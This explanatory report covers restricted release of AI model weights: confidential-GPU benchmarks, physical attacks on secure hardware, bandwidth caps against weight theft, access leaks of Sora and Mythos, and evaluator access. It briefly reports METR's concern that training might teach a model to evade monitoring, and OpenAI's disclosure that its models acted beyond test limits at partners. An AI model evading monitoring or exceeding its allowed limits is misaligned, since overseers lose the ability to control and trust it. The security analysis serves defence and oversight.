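Recipients keep their data on site and can't open the weights. If the program only answers prompts, they can do no more research than with a sampling interface, even though they own the machine. A program that allowed retraining or returned activations would be more useful, but would also give a clever user more ways to extract the weights.

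Published measurements of the slowdown differ. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that protected mode reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 chip by 4% to 8%, and by less with bigger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on the same kind of chip. Total output fell 15.0% for a small Mistral model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and 17.5% for a larger Qwen model, from 994 to 820. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

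Much of the variation comes from software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 chip with a well-configured system, and 30% to 40% with standard software. The calculations themselves ran at almost full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands sent to them. In one test, a step that needed about 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long in protected mode, but only 4% longer once the researchers had bundled the commands together. Training performance fell by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, though they also report the high ones.

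So a competent customer can probably use the protection without losing too much speed. It is more doubtful that the protection keeps the weights safe from that customer, and none of these speed tests examined that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chipmakers have given up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, so users have to trust whoever houses the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's system, finds that the system isn't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

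In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection in Intel and AMD processors, and use that to defeat Nvidia's as well, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges the attack and says the company plans no fix, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks.

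This gap matters for restricted release because the recipient has physical access to the hardware. The attack takes far more skill and effort than uploading a file, so protected hardware would probably stop an impulsive leaker such as the one who leaked Miqu. It is a poor defence against a recipient with a good laboratory and a strong motive. A better arrangement is for the recipient to rent protected machines from a cloud company, so that neither the recipient nor the developer has physical access to them. Both then have to trust the cloud company, and a customer whose data can't leave its own building would still need the hardware on site.

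### Limits on outgoing data

Even a person who can read the weights still has to get them out. A developer can slow this down by restricting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. The 130 GB file of a model with 65 billion weights is 1,040 billion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second it takes:

1,040 billion ÷ 1 billion = 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes

At 1 megabit per second, the same file takes 1,000 times as long to send, or about 12 days. That gives the developer's security staff a reasonable chance of noticing the transfer.

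Text needs very little bandwidth. At about 4 bytes per token, a model producing 100 tokens a second for one user sends 3,200 bits a second, so a 1-megabit-per-second line could serve about 300 such users at once. The same line would slow someone studying the model's internals much more. Llama 3.1 405B's full activations for a 1,000-token article come to 4.1 GB, which would take more than nine hours to send.

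A cap on the total data sent is more useful than a cap on speed, because a speed limit alone isn't enough against a patient insider. Over a six-week visit, a 1-megabit-per-second line could carry 454 GB, more than three copies of the 130 GB file. Quantising the weights to 4 bits first would cut the time for one copy from 12 days to three. To keep the total below 1% of the file over the visit, the developer would have to limit the average speed to about 2,900 bits a second, slightly less than one continuous stream of text uses.

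The method is also much harder to apply to a popular service. A million simultaneous users at 100 tokens a second would need 3.2 gigabits a second, and at that rate someone who managed to disguise the file as answers could send it out in under six minutes. Developers can avoid this problem for an unreleased model by keeping it on separate machines with a low-bandwidth connection. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop a person from carrying the file out on a disk.

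RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommends physical limits on bandwidth, along with special hardware that would let people run a model without reading its weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, threatening them and planting someone on the staff, so much of its advice is about people who already have permission. It advises developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people read them, set up a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and harden the interfaces that everyone else uses. It also notes that attackers could get in through suppliers, and recommends hiring outside teams to attack the developer's defences.

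Sending weights to a partner undoes much of the protection these measures provide, because the partner's employees become insiders whom the developer didn't hire and can't monitor, as Mistral found with Miqu. The European Union's 2025 code of practice has since adopted several of the measures, including limits on output from interfaces that can reach unreleased weights.

### Access leaks

Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's servers but can't stop an authorised user from letting others use the model. On 26 November 2024 a group of artists put a page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos with Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. OpenAI had given about 300 artists early access, and the page apparently used some of those artists' credentials to send visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers. In an open letter, the group complained that a company worth $150 billion was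 using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they needed the company's approval before showing any video. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary.

After about three hours, OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists, including those who hadn't taken part in the protest. The protest caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but nobody outside the company was left with a working copy of Sora. Meta had no comparable way to withdraw access to LLaMA once the torrent appeared. OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

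Being able to revoke access is of little use until the developer knows whose access to revoke. OpenAI could react so quickly because the artists wanted attention. The people who got into Anthropic's Mythos model, partly through a contractor's access, kept quiet. Bloomberg revealed what they were doing only after two weeks, and they still had access then, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

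They guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of their people could use the model, and the risk grows with the number of users. He also concluded that China must have gained access, but that is a guess, because one contractor's carelessness is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has done.

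The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but another group might have. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker with two weeks of access could have kept a list of such flaws and exploited them long after losing access. Hosting a dangerous model therefore limits how many outsiders can use it and for how long, but some of the harm can still be permanent.

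### How much evaluators should see

Outside evaluators accept that developers have secrets, but argue that API access isn't enough to answer some important questions. METR (2026), writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, warned that further training might only teach a model to evade monitoring more successfully. Evaluators can't rule this out by testing a finished model before release, because they would need to see inside the developer's systems. METR also thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets before publication.

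Charnock and colleagues add that a developer could build a copy of its systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to verify that it matched the real ones, which change constantly. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal.

According to the same paper, developers worry mainly that evaluators may learn trade secrets, may find something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits, and will take up staff time. The worry about trade secrets is legitimate, but vetting, waiting periods and company devices address much of it. Embarrassment is a weaker reason to refuse access, since evaluators are there to find faults. However, a company that refuses all evaluators avoids the bad publicity, which creates an unfair incentive to refuse.

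Testing models outside the developer's premises has its own dangers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the limits of tests at two outside partners, partly because of how the partners had set up the tests. Developers can cite this as a reason for tighter conditions, and it is also a reason to bring evaluators on site, where the developer can help contain the model.

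On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before release. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research, but named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Evaluators might come to OpenAI's offices for the most sensitive work. The company also published principles for assessors, which included giving it time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

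The programme began on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

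Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms. Early access during training helps because evaluators can find a problem while the developer can still easily change the model. The restrictions on talking to staff or reading messages protect other secrets, and perhaps the company's reputation, but none of them is needed to keep the weights from leaking, since the assessors work on OpenAI's devices.

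Anthropic faces a different objection because it chose its own evaluators and will pay for them. Constantin reports that it will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to supply them. Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither kind of funding exists yet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which makes its report easier to trust, but it can't publish what it finds in the internal-only models, which nobody else outside the company can check.
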